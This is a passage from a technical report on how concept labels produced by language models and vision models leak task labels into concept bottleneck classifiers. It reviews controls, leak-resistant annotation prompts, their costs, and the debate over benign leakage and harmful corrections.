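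Collecting more human answers for each text can help tell these cases apart. If three people make independent mistakes and each is 90% accurate, their majority answer is 97.2% accurate and predicts the label with 78.3% accuracy. The surplus then falls from 6 points to less than 2, whereas a surplus caused by leakage would not shrink this way.

Halo effects in the human values do the opposite. People who read an enthusiastic review may assume that the decor was good, and the human essay raters in Sunkavalli's audit showed some residual halo. Human answers with this bias would predict the label better than the true values do, which would raise the baseline and hide the same fault in the annotator. Collecting more human answers wouldn't fix this, because people who read the same review tend to form the same impression.

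Yes-or-no human values are hard to compare with an annotator's soft scores, as in the CUB audit, because soft scores can carry legitimate detail that yes-or-no values lack. The simplest solution is for people to answer on the same scale as the annotator. Rounding the annotator's scores takes less work but may remove leaked information along with the legitimate detail.

Synthetic data avoid human error because the researcher sets the true concept values. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of robots whose type depends on body parts such as the shape of the feet. A bottleneck trained on true values for 12 concepts reached 85.7% accuracy when given the correct values. Another bottleneck, trained on CLIP's labels for the same 12 concepts, reached 71.9% using its own scores. The second accuracy did not exceed the first, so this comparison shows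 no sign of leakage.

But when the researchers replaced the second bottleneck's scores with the correct values, its accuracy fell to 53.6%. It fell by a similar amount when they rounded its scores to yes or no, which didn't change its answer for any concept. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was relying on leaked information in the soft scores. Some of the drop may instead be because its final classifier had learned from soft scores and wasn't suited to zeros and ones. Either way, the lack of a surplus did not mean that the classifier was using the concepts as their names suggest.

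### Text data for the comparison

Few text datasets have concept values assigned by people. Skirzyński and colleagues list the ten datasets that bottleneck papers use most, based on 123 papers since 2020. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, is the only text dataset on the list. It appears in 4 papers, while CUB appears in 72. CEBaB has 15,089 reviews with human labels for four concepts, including food. Skirzyński and colleagues describe these labels as noisy, subjective and sometimes missing, so a baseline built on CEBaB would also be a reference band.

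The data needed to compare human and ChatGPT concept labels directly already exist. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label the concepts that humans had labeled in CEBaB and in a smaller set of film reviews, using the same three values ("positive", "negative" and "unknown"). They used its labels to check its accuracy, and released both the human and the ChatGPT labels. Fitting the same classifier to each would show whether ChatGPT's labels predict the rating better than the human ones. CEBaB would be the better choice, since only 100 film reviews have human labels.

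Tan and colleagues' main results can't show how accurately correct concept values would predict the label, because they compare networks trained on different concepts and different reviews. But they do show why that baseline would be useful. A jointly trained bottleneck based on RoBERTa predicted CEBaB ratings with 71.0% accuracy, nearly the same as the 71.4% for an ordinary RoBERTa, even though the bottleneck had only four concepts. Tan and colleagues preferred joint training partly because it aligned the concept scores better with the task labels. Better alignment could mean the network had learned the concepts well, but leakage would have the same effect. If the four human labels alone predicted the rating with about 71% accuracy, the bottleneck would have no extra accuracy for leakage to explain.

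## Do meaningless concepts predict the label just as well?

A baseline built on human concept values is expensive because people have to annotate every text or image. The random-concept control doesn't require this annotation. The researcher replaces the concepts with meaningless or irrelevant ones, reruns the pipeline and compares the accuracy. Everything else stays the same, including the number of concepts, the annotator, the answer format and the type of classifier.

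Suppose a bottleneck identifies 75% of birds using concepts such as "red wings" and 70% using random words. These accuracies justify crediting the concept names with at most 5 percentage points. The original scores could still be correct, because the true values of good concepts might also identify 75% of the birds, and random words might reach a similar accuracy in a different way. We can't determine whether the scores are correct from accuracy alone.

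### Random names on bird photographs

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this control on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They started with VLG-CBM, an image bottleneck in which a language model lists concepts for each species and an object detector, Grounding DINO, marks them in the photographs. The original version uses class-conditioned annotation, meaning the detector searches for a concept only in photographs of species whose list contains it.

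The researchers replaced each concept name with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the annotator more likely to find the concept in at least some photographs. With these names, the bottleneck still came close to the 76.7% accuracy of an ordinary network, and one or two concepts accounted for nearly all of each prediction. The same happened with real names. Both results would be expected if class-conditioned marks reveal the class whatever the concepts mean.

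They then used the detector to search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names. It was slightly higher with real names than with random ones, but only when few concepts contributed to each prediction.

De Santis and colleagues also tested their own system, which takes its concepts from a trained image network. A sparse autoencoder, which splits the network's internal signals into separate features, finds candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each one from example photographs, then marks whether it is present in each of up to about 1,000 photographs, without regard to species. A new layer learns to predict these marks.

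When both used random names, this system was about as accurate as VLG-CBM with every photograph annotated. With real names, it was more accurate than with random ones when about five concepts accounted for each prediction, reaching 73.7%. This advantage disappeared when ten or more concepts contributed.

The names may not account for all of that lead. When GPT-4.1 annotated the real concepts, it also saw 25 reference photographs for each one. The researchers left these out of the random run to avoid revealing the original concepts. In a separate test against CUB's human labels, reference photographs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.5%, so they probably helped the real concepts here too.

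### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues control the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which is how many concepts it takes, on average, to explain most of a prediction. Let s_k(i) be the score of concept k for image i, and w_kr the weight that the final classifier gives this concept for class r. The size of the concept's contribution is

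u_kr(i) = |s_k(i) × w_kr|.

For N images and R classes,

NCC_τ = (1 / NR) Σ_i Σ_r (the smallest m for which the m largest u_kr(i) add up to at least τ × Σ_k u_kr(i)).

The researchers set τ to 0.95, so NCC counts the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution.

Here is an invented example for a restaurant review and a single class, "positive".

| Concept | Score | Weight | Size of contribution |
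|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Service | −1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Decor | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Parking | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Music | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 10. Food and service cover 90% of that, and adding decor raises the share to 96%, so this review needs three concepts. If a second review needed only one, the NCC for the pair would be 2.

A low NCC makes explanations shorter, but the bottleneck can still use many concepts overall, because the concepts used can differ from image to image. At an NCC of 5, De Santis and colleagues' bird classifier still gave a non-zero weight to 271 of its 278 concepts. An older measure counts the non-zero weights per class, and NCC is equivalent to it when τ is 1.

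NCC also doesn't measure whether the scores match their names. The class-conditioned bottleneck with random words had an NCC of about 1.5, so its explanations were very short, but they were meaningless. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC does not eliminate leakage, since bottlenecks trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

### Rebuilding the features from many scores

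If a bottleneck has many soft scores based on similarity, random names can predict the label even when the annotation procedure never uses the label. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design. GPT-3 writes the concepts, and CLIP, a model that converts both images and text into vectors, scores them. Each score is the dot product of the image's vector and the concept's vector. A linear classifier predicts the label from these scores.

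Let v be the image's vector, with D numbers, and let T be a table with one row for each of the K concept vectors. The scores are then

s = Tv.

If there are at least D concepts and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions, one can solve for the original vector:

v = T⁺s,

where T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T. Any linear classifier W that works on the image's vector can therefore work equally well on the scores, because Wv = (WT⁺)s. The final classifier only has to learn the weights WT⁺, and it doesn't matter what the concepts mean.

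For example, suppose an image's vector has two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and v₁ alone separates two species. The vector for "pizza" is (1, 1) and the vector for "lantern" is (1, −1), so the image's scores for the two words are v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. Half their sum is v₁, so a classifier that gives the two scores equal weights can separate the species perfectly, and its explanation will list "pizza" and "lantern" as equally important.

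Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the effect widely known in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. Using CLIP vectors of 512 numbers, they compared GPT-3's bird attributes with concepts made of one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, the random ones were as accurate as the GPT-3 attributes. Cutting the random concepts to 256 barely reduced accuracy, but with only 64 it dropped sharply.

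Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP's vectors for random words are almost at right angles, so together they preserve nearly all of the image's vector. To check this, they tried concepts with similar meanings, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random words when there were many concepts, because their vectors overlap, but better when there were few, probably because wing colour is at least relevant to birds.

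*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to bottlenecks that add a concept layer to an already trained network. The researchers used random directions in place of words, so there was no annotator. On four image datasets, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as they added directions. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. They also trained a decoder to recover the network's features from the random scores, and its error fell as the number of scores grew.

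They also explain why fewer than D scores can be enough. If the features of real images all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random scores recover them exactly. The proof assumes that the original network's last step is linear and that any function applied to the scores is reversible. If the features lie on a curved surface, recovery takes more scores and may need a more flexible classifier. Features with fewer than D dimensions could explain why Yan and colleagues could discard half of their random words.

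It probably also explains much of the accuracy that remained when De Santis and colleagues stopped using the species to annotate. Their bird network has 512 features, and the two bottlenecks had 535 and 278 concepts. They cite earlier findings that about half as many concepts as features can be enough when the final classifier may use all of the concepts. Limiting each prediction to a few concepts (low NCC) makes the features harder to rebuild, so only then could the real names outperform meaningless ones. With class-conditioned annotation, the limit made little difference because a single mark already identified the species.

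Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same weakness using real but irrelevant concepts. They used terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law to classify everyday photographs into 100 categories. When the concept layer and the final classifier were both linear, they combined into one linear classifier, and accuracy stayed above 85% with either Roman law terms or random strings of letters. Adding a non-linear step to the concept layer reduced accuracy with irrelevant concepts by about 25 points, to around 60%, still far above the 1% expected from random guessing.

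Schmalwasser and colleagues demonstrate another test, which can be used when the correct rule from concepts to labels is known. They used synthetic images of objects defined by shape, colour and texture. They trained a bottleneck on concept labels from Grounding DINO, and a classifier fitted to its scores identified the objects perfectly. When they replaced that classifier with the correct rule, accuracy fell to 4%, just above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The scores contained enough information to identify the objects, but they did not represent the concepts they were named after. Leakage could explain this, but so could poor concept labels.

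### Why a few yes-or-no answers are different

All these experiments used images, and rebuilding features is less of a concern for a text bottleneck with a few categorical answers. Five yes-or-no answers can form only 32 patterns, which is too few to rebuild a vector of several hundred numbers. The language model also answers each question by reading the text, so the answers are not simply different projections of one fixed vector.

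Yan and colleagues predicted bird species with 28.7% accuracy using CLIP's similarity scores for 32 attributes, compared with 9.8% using human labels for the same attributes, weighted by the annotators' confidence. They attribute the difference to noise in the human labels, but the scores may also have carried information about the photograph beyond the named attributes.

Some text systems are more exposed to leakage. Sun and colleagues' classifier starts from similarity scores for hundreds of concepts, much like the image systems. Hard answers also offer less protection if a network learns from them and passes its own soft scores to the classifier. In De Santis and colleagues' experiment, for example, annotators gave yes-or-no marks, but the final classifier received continuous scores.

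A few hard answers can leak the label, but not by rebuilding features. In a text bottleneck, the random-concept control is therefore mainly useful for testing whether the annotator's impression of the text affects its answers.

### A version for text

Nonsense concepts make a poor control for leakage. A language model asked whether a restaurant review mentions a "bird pizza" will probably answer no every time. A constant answer can't predict the label, so the control would show no leakage even if the model regularly guessed from a review's enthusiasm that the service was good. Terms from Roman law would have the same problem.

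A better control uses ordinary questions whose true answers are known to be unrelated to the label, but which an annotator might answer from its general impression. Some should be favourable, such as "Was parking easy?", and others unfavourable, such as "Was the street noisy?" They should be about as vague and evaluative as the real questions, because a halo effect is less likely with concrete facts.

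The researcher can't assume that these concepts are irrelevant, because happy customers may be more likely to mention easy parking, for example. People should therefore answer the same questions for a sample of the reviews, without seeing the ratings. The researcher can then test whether the language model's answers predict the label better than people's answers do.

In this invented example, half of the reviews are positive. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. Reviews that don't mention the subject count as "no".

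| Question | Humans, positive reviews | Humans, negative reviews | Model, positive reviews | Model, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was parking easy? | 12% | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Was the street noisy? | 9% | 11% | 7% | 25% |

Human answers to either question predict the label with 51% accuracy, close to chance. The model's answers predict it with 61% accuracy for parking and 59% for noise. Consistent with a halo effect, the model's answer to the favourable question is yes more often when the review is positive, and its answer to the unfavourable question is yes more often when the review is negative.

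Using both tones helps rule out review length as the cause of the leakage. Positive reviews might be longer, and the model might answer "yes" more often to any question about a long text. "Yes" answers to both questions would then be more common for positive reviews, and the scores would still leak the label, but because of length rather than a favourable impression.

For the full control, the researcher would use as many irrelevant concepts as the bottleneck has real ones, with the same answer options. They would then fit the same type of classifier to the model's answers and to the human answers. Ideally, they would repeat this with several sets of concepts, because one set may be unusually easy or hard to answer. Tapli and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between training runs with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones.

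Even if the model's answers predict the label no better than the human answers do, the real concepts may still leak the label through correct inference. This control cannot detect such leakage because it leaves out concepts that correlate with the label.

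## Which annotation procedures keep the label out of the scores?

Baselines and control concepts detect leakage only after the annotator has scored the texts. A designer can prevent some of it beforehand by changing what the annotator sees and which answers it may give. Consider an invented pipeline that predicts whether restaurant reviews are positive from 20 concepts. It makes one call per review, using this prompt:

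> We are predicting whether restaurant reviews are positive or negative. Read the review and answer yes or no to each of the 20 questions below. After each answer, quote a passage that supports it.
>
> 1. Was the service good?
> 2. Was the decor attractive?
> …
> 20. Would the customer recommend the restaurant?
>
> Review: [full text]

Before fitting the classifier, the pipeline also deletes every "yes" answer to a favourable question from reviews whose recorded label is negative. Almost every part of this design can leak the label into the scores.

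### Hiding the task and scoring every text

The simplest fix is to delete the prompt's first sentence, which names the task and both classes. This removes the most direct source of leakage in the prompt and requires no extra model calls. The annotator can still infer the task from the questions or the rating from the review. The task's name sometimes clarifies an ambiguous concept, so without it the concept's definition must be clear on its own. Most published prompts already leave out the task, but only an ablation experiment can show whether leaving it out changes the scores.

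Keeping the label out of the scores also requires removing the deletion step. If the annotator scores every concept on every review and nobody uses the label to edit the answers, class-conditioned annotation can't occur. De Santis and colleagues' bird classifier became much less accurate after the same change.

This repair adds no work for the restaurant pipeline, which already includes answers to all 20 questions for each review. For a pipeline that checks each text only for its own class's concepts, the number of answers doubles with two classes and rises 14-fold with the 14 classes of DBpedia, if the classes have equally long lists. The designer can reduce this work by annotating only a sample of texts, as long as the label doesn't determine which concepts each text is checked for.

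### One concept per call

Asking about one concept per call keeps the model's earlier answers from influencing later ones. A general impression of the review can still affect each answer, because every call contains the whole review.

The most direct evidence comes from Sunkavalli's essay audit, where scoring one competency per call roughly halved the residual halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives a better idea of the cost. In its September 2026 comparison, three inexpensive language models judged 1,021 essays, answers and dialogues, first with a separate request for each criterion and eight days later with the whole rubric in one request.

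| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, one criterion at a time | 5,003 | 5,003 | 5,003 |
| Requests, whole rubric | 1,021 | 1,021 | 1,021 |
| Cost, one criterion at a time | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost, whole rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Cost ratio | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Separate judging took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the model generates, and it has to write a verdict and an explanation for each criterion whether it judges the criteria separately or together. DeepSeek's low cost ratio partly reflects a change in which companies hosted the model, and at list prices it would have been 1.56. The ratio tended to rise with the number of criteria. For Gemini it reached 2.47 on dialogues with ten criteria, so a pipeline with 20 concepts would probably cost more than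 the table suggests.

Some providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. In these runs the criterion came before the text, so the discount covered the standard instructions but almost never the text. Putting the text first could extend the discount to the text for most of the 20 questions. This would save more on long hospital notes than on short reviews.

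Separate requests did not make the models agree better with human labels overall. Of 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets of texts), only four showed a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. Luna and Gemini were about 6 percentage points more accurate on learners' essays when they saw the whole rubric. With separate requests, Luna was 5.3 points more accurate on answers to everyday questions, and Gemini was 4.5 points more accurate on assistant replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

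The choice of method changed individual verdicts. Repeating the whole-rubric requests changed 7% to 14% of verdicts, depending on the model. Switching between the two methods raised that share by a further 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points, although model updates during the eight days may explain part of the increase.

These figures measure agreement, consistency and cost. They don't measure the halo effect, which the paper cites only as a reason for judging criteria separately. A test for the halo effect would check whether a model's errors on different criteria become more correlated when it is given the whole rubric.

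One of the essay results is consistent with a halo effect. When Luna scored each criterion in a separate request, its accuracy was 44.6% for cohesion, 13.2% for syntax and 7.8% for phraseology. When it was given the whole rubric, the figures were 32.6%, 30.6% and 19.4%. The accuracies could have converged because scoring the criteria together made Luna's scores for them more similar, but other causes are possible.

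Putting several reviews in one prompt and asking about a single concept also saves calls. Ludan and colleagues use batch inference to reduce costs, citing a method that groups inputs this way. Such a prompt keeps answers about other concepts out of the context, but the annotator may judge each review relative to the others.

### Letting the annotator answer "not stated"

The leaky prompt allows only "yes" and "no", so a review that never mentions the decor still gets a decor score. Adding "not stated" as an option gives the annotator a correct answer for such reviews.

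The table shows how well a majority vote over five concept scores predicts the label when the scores come from the hypothetical annotator from earlier. That annotator answers correctly on the 60% of reviews with clear evidence about a concept and copies the label on the other 40%, and the true concepts are unrelated to the label. "Not stated" counts as no vote, and ties are broken at random.

| Permitted answers | Clear cases (60%) | Unclear cases (40%) | Accuracy of the vote |
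|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Correct | Copies the label | 83.7% |
| "Not stated" also allowed, used in half of the unclear cases | Correct | Half "not stated", half copy the label | 69.4% |
| "Not stated" also allowed, used in all unclear cases | Correct | "Not stated" | 50.0% |

Letting the annotator abstain shouldn't change the scores in clear cases, and it removes leakage only where the annotator uses the option. Models may not use it much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three language models could say they were unable to assess a criterion, but they did so in only 12 to 29 of 5,003 separate judgments. Most of those criteria were probably answerable, so the low rate doesn't show that the models guessed when they should have abstained.

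An annotator's decision to abstain can depend on the label. For example, it might answer "yes" when an enthusiastic review omits the service, but "not stated" when a lukewarm one does. The answers would then leak the label, even though some abstentions are correct. Correct abstentions can also predict the label without leakage, because human annotators with the same options would record the same fact about the text. If 50% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones really omit the service, a correct "not stated" predicts the label with 60% accuracy.

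"Not stated" and "mixed" should also be separate answers. Ludan and colleagues' criteria for build quality assign "uncertain" both to vague reviews and to reviews that mix praise and criticism. Their pipeline scores "uncertain" as 0, along with "not applicable" and any response it can't parse. A 0 can therefore mean that the review was mixed, that it didn't mention build quality, or that the response couldn't be parsed.

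### Judging from the quoted passage alone

With the leaky prompt, the model gives each answer before quoting the review, so it will choose a quotation that fits the answer. If it has answered that the service was good in a review that never mentions the staff, it might quote "We had a wonderful evening," which appears in the review but doesn't describe the service.

Ludan and colleagues use a better order. They prompt GPT-4 to extract snippets for each possible answer, reason about them and then choose an answer, so it can't pick a quotation to justify an answer it has already written. But GPT-4 reads the whole review before choosing the snippets and still has it in context when answering, so its impression of the review can affect both steps.

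A second call can fix the last step by showing a model only the quoted passage and the concept question. A model that sees "We had a wonderful evening" and a question about the service has little reason to answer anything except "not stated". If q(x) is the passage that the first call selects from text x, the score S depends on the text only through q(x), and therefore

I(S;Y) ≤ I(q(x);Y).

The score can't contain more information about the label Y than the passage does. This limit helps only if the passage covers little beyond the concept being scored. For example, the passage "Five stars for everything, including the waiters" would include the rating in the second call's input.

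The first call can still leak the label through its choice of passage. Suppose some reviews both praise and criticize the service, and the model always quotes the comment that matches the overall rating. The second model would judge each quotation correctly, but its scores would match the label on those reviews. Asking for every relevant sentence reduces this risk. A program can check that the copied sentences appear in the review, though it can't check that none are missing. Whole sentences are also safer than fragments, since the model could shorten "no sign of pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

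Nobody seems to have directly tested passage-only judging in a text bottleneck. The closest evidence is Saralajew and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs. Limiting each concept score to a small patch of the photograph made the scores much worse at predicting the species but only slightly less accurate about the concepts.

The benefit comes from hiding the rest of the text, and a different model adds little if it sees everything the first one saw. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers rather than text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. A fresh call to the same model may therefore judge passages about as well as a second model would.

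A cheap model such as Jev may also be good enough for this step. Jev cost about six cents for all 5,003 judgments and was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons. It judged full texts, so these results are only a rough guide to how well it would judge short passages.

McInerney and colleagues use a simpler way to restrict what the annotator sees. They split each hospital note into as many as four chunks of up to 512 tokens, ask the question about each chunk separately and keep the highest score. A statement in one chunk can't influence the answer about another. But if a chunk includes the final diagnosis, the annotator can still score a concept too high even though the chunk never mentions it. Because the highest score is kept, one such error is enough to raise the score for the whole note.

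### Who writes the questions, and what they ask

Using a different model as the annotator in Ludan and colleagues' pipeline would not remove the hints that GPT-4 leaves in the questions. The two models might also make similar mistakes. A separate annotator helps only if the model that writes the questions hasn't seen the labels, or if someone removes the hints before annotation.

*REC-CBM* more fully separates writing the concepts from scoring them. Three experts wrote the concepts and rubrics for grading students' answers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the concept scores. The experts then reviewed the scores and settled inconsistent cases by discussion and majority vote. No language model that had seen the grades wrote the concepts or rubrics, but the experts knew the task and could have hinted at it. The main drawback is the time the experts must spend. The three datasets required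 about 374,000 concept scores, so the experts could easily have missed a mistake that both models made.

The content of the questions matters as much as who writes them, and McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are easy to verify in the text. When the evidence is visible, the annotator has less need to guess from its general impression, and a person can catch its mistakes. In Ludan and colleagues' paper, three co-authors rated GPT-4's concepts and judged 9% of them harder to measure than the task label itself. These concepts are probably the most likely to leak the label, because inferring it is easier than answering the question.

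Choosing concepts that can be checked against the text can reduce accuracy. On Yelp reviews, the concept "Customer Recommendation", which nearly restates the rating, greatly reduced the error of Ludan and colleagues' classifier. "Mention of Overpricing", a specific claim that a reader can look for, made little difference.

Concrete questions don't guarantee faithful scores, either. When McInerney and colleagues predicted hospital readmission from Flan-T5's answers, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) was among the most important features. It was not among them when they used recorded diagnosis codes instead, and they suspect that Flan-T5 had scored it badly. They also caution that clinicians may not check a feature even when they can.

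### The repaired prompts and their cost

The repaired restaurant pipeline replaces "Was the service good?" with a narrower question about how quickly the staff served the customer. It replaces the question about recommending the restaurant, which restates the label, with one about whether the customer sent food back. The first prompt only collects evidence, one concept at a time:

> Review: [full text]
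>
> Copy word for word every sentence that describes how quickly the staff served the customer, even if the sentences disagree. If there are none, write "none". Do not judge the service.

If the model finds any sentences, a fresh call receives them without the rest of the review:

> Sentences: [copied sentences]
>
> How do these sentences describe the speed of service? Answer "fast", "slow", "mixed" or "not stated". Use only what the sentences say.

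When the first call returns "none", the pipeline records "not stated" without a second call. The number of calls therefore depends on how many concepts the reviews discuss. Unless otherwise noted, the table is based on an average of 6 discussed concepts out of 20.

| Procedure | Calls for 1,000 reviews and 20 concepts |
|---|---|
| Leaky prompt, all concepts in one call | 1,000 |
| One call per concept, without passage-only judging | 20,000 |
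| Repaired prompts | 26,000 |
| Repaired prompts, if every review discusses every concept | 40,000 |
| One call to collect the sentences for all 20 concepts, then separate passage-only calls | 7,000 |

The 6,000 passage-only calls are short, so their share of the bill would be smaller than their share of the calls. Hospital notes would cost far more if they had to be split into chunks. At four chunks per note, collecting the evidence for 20 concepts, one at a time, from 1,000 notes would take 80,000 calls.

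The 7,000-call version is a reasonable compromise for a limited budget. The sentences the model copies for one concept can influence what it copies for the next, but each verdict comes from a call that contains only the sentences about that concept.

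## Is leaked information always harmful, and can the classifier contain it?

Changing the annotation procedure means scoring every text again, which may cost too much once a language model has scored a large dataset. The alternative is to keep the scores and choose a classifier that limits the harm from leakage. Some researchers also argue that a bottleneck often needs extra information about the label, so designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

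### The case against leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage, sorts the usual objections into three groups: leakage makes explanations misleading, it makes human corrections unreliable, and it lets the classifier rely on shortcuts that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga answers only the first two and treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

The coin-flip example supports both of them. Eleven leaky scores predict the label with 92.2% accuracy, although the true concepts are unrelated to it. A reader who looked at the classifier's weights would conclude that all eleven concepts matter, when none does. Correcting the scores also makes the predictions worse. Replacing one concept's scores with the true values lowers accuracy to 90.1%, replacing five lowers it to 77.8%, and replacing all eleven to 50%.

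### The case for tolerating some leakage

The defence, published in June 2026, starts from incomplete concept sets. Annotating many concepts is expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete set, any accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow has to come from extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few people will accept a much less accurate model just because it is easier to interpret.

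Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model's representation of concept i has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a remainder Rᵢ that a correction leaves alone. Let R be all the remainders together, C the true concepts, X the input and Y the label. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C).

The remainders must contain nearly everything the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. The second condition is localisation:

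I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Ĉ₋ᵢ is the model's representation of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ is their true values. The replaceable part must add about as much information about the label as the true concept would. Suppose a restaurant's rating depends on food, service and price, but the bottleneck names only food and service. The remainders should then record the price, and what the model knows about the food should be in the part that a food correction replaces.

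To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

L_int = the average label loss after every concept has been set to its true value.

Under some assumptions, minimising L_int maximises sufficiency, but it doesn't directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

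The main experiment used the CUB bird photographs with only 22 concepts. It compared two bottlenecks. The first had 500 unnamed activations in addition to its 22 concept scores and was trained with a heavy weight on L_int. The second was trained independently and had only the 22 scores.

| | With 500 extra activations and L_int | 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
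| Concept accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The larger model also improved when it received correct concept values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The larger and smaller models shared 4.3 of the five on average, while two runs of the smaller model shared 4.5. The overlap was only 2.0 when the larger model was trained without L_int. The larger model therefore seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the smaller one.

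In a further test, an ordinary network learned to respond to concept corrections through 22 chosen neurons, even though it was not explicitly trained to predict the concepts. Those neurons matched the concepts with an average area under the curve of 80.8%.

This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond well to corrections. The concept accuracies are less convincing, because the CUB audit found that a model can score well on the usual class-level concept labels by recognising the species.

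### Why the defence doesn't cover an ordinary text pipeline

Espinosa Zarlenga counts the 500 extra activations as leakage. In this report's terms, they are a residual channel, an explicit input that carries information that the named concepts lack. A reader can see that the channel exists and knows that no concept explains it.

A typical language-model pipeline has only one answer per concept. Correcting the answer replaces all of it, so there is no remainder R and I(Y;R | C) is zero. Sufficiency then requires I(Y;X | C) to be about zero as well, so the concepts must already be complete. But if they are complete, the scores can't add information about the label beyond the true concepts. Any substantial leakage into the answers therefore fails the definition of benign leakage. The argument for benign leakage supports storing the missing information separately from the concept answers.

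### A correction that makes the prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues show that the two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, don't guarantee safe corrections even when a residual channel exists. They define intervention harm as the increase in average loss when correct values replace some or all of the concept scores. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

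The proof constructs an example. Let the label be a number, Y = C + 10U, where C is a named concept, U is a factor that the concept set omits, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept score Ĉ is wrong 1% of the time. The residual Z doesn't store U directly. It records whether U differs from the score:

Z = 0 if U = Ĉ, and 1 if U ≠ Ĉ.

The classifier recovers U by comparing Z with the score. This works even when the score is wrong, because Z was computed from the same score. In those cases the prediction is off by 1, since only C is wrong. The average squared error over all cases is 0.01.

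Now suppose a person corrects the wrong score. Z stays the same, so the classifier compares Z with the corrected score, which Z wasn't computed from, and gets U wrong. The prediction is off by 10, and the average squared error rises to 1. Localisation holds exactly, with 1 bit on each side, but sufficiency falls short by 0.08 bits out of 1. Making the scorer's mistakes rarer closes that gap, and increasing the weight on U can make the harm arbitrarily large.

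Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone can't ensure useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on how the classifier uses its inputs. The example goes further, because refitting the classifier barely helps. With this Z, even the best possible classifier for corrected scores has an average squared error of 0.99. If Z had stored U, a correction would have removed all the error, and L_int rewards that arrangement. The theorem therefore shows that approximate sufficiency is too weak a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every residual channel makes corrections dangerous.

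### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int has a different weakness in practice, because it covers only the case in which every concept is correct. Someone reviewing a model with 50 concepts will probably check only three or four. Verghese and colleagues call an increase in loss after correcting some of the concepts "partial harm", and an increase after correcting all of them "endpoint harm".

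The researchers tested models trained with and without L_int on CUB, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and human labels for individual photographs. All the models had residual channels. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models trained without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with it, so L_int prevented harm on average once every concept was corrected. But when the researchers corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders, in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

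Their remedy is a second training term. Let A be the concepts already corrected and ℓ_A the loss at that point. For randomly chosen A and one further concept i, the term is

L_mono = the average of max(0, ℓ_{A and i} − ℓ_A).

This term is positive only if correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. Adding it to L_int reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without either term.

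More than half of the orders were still harmful at some point, but this counts any increase in average loss, however small, and the remaining harm was slight on this dataset. Harm of both kinds was greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained. Using random orders is also a limitation, because real reviewers choose what to check and may focus on concepts that look wrong.

### Hard scores

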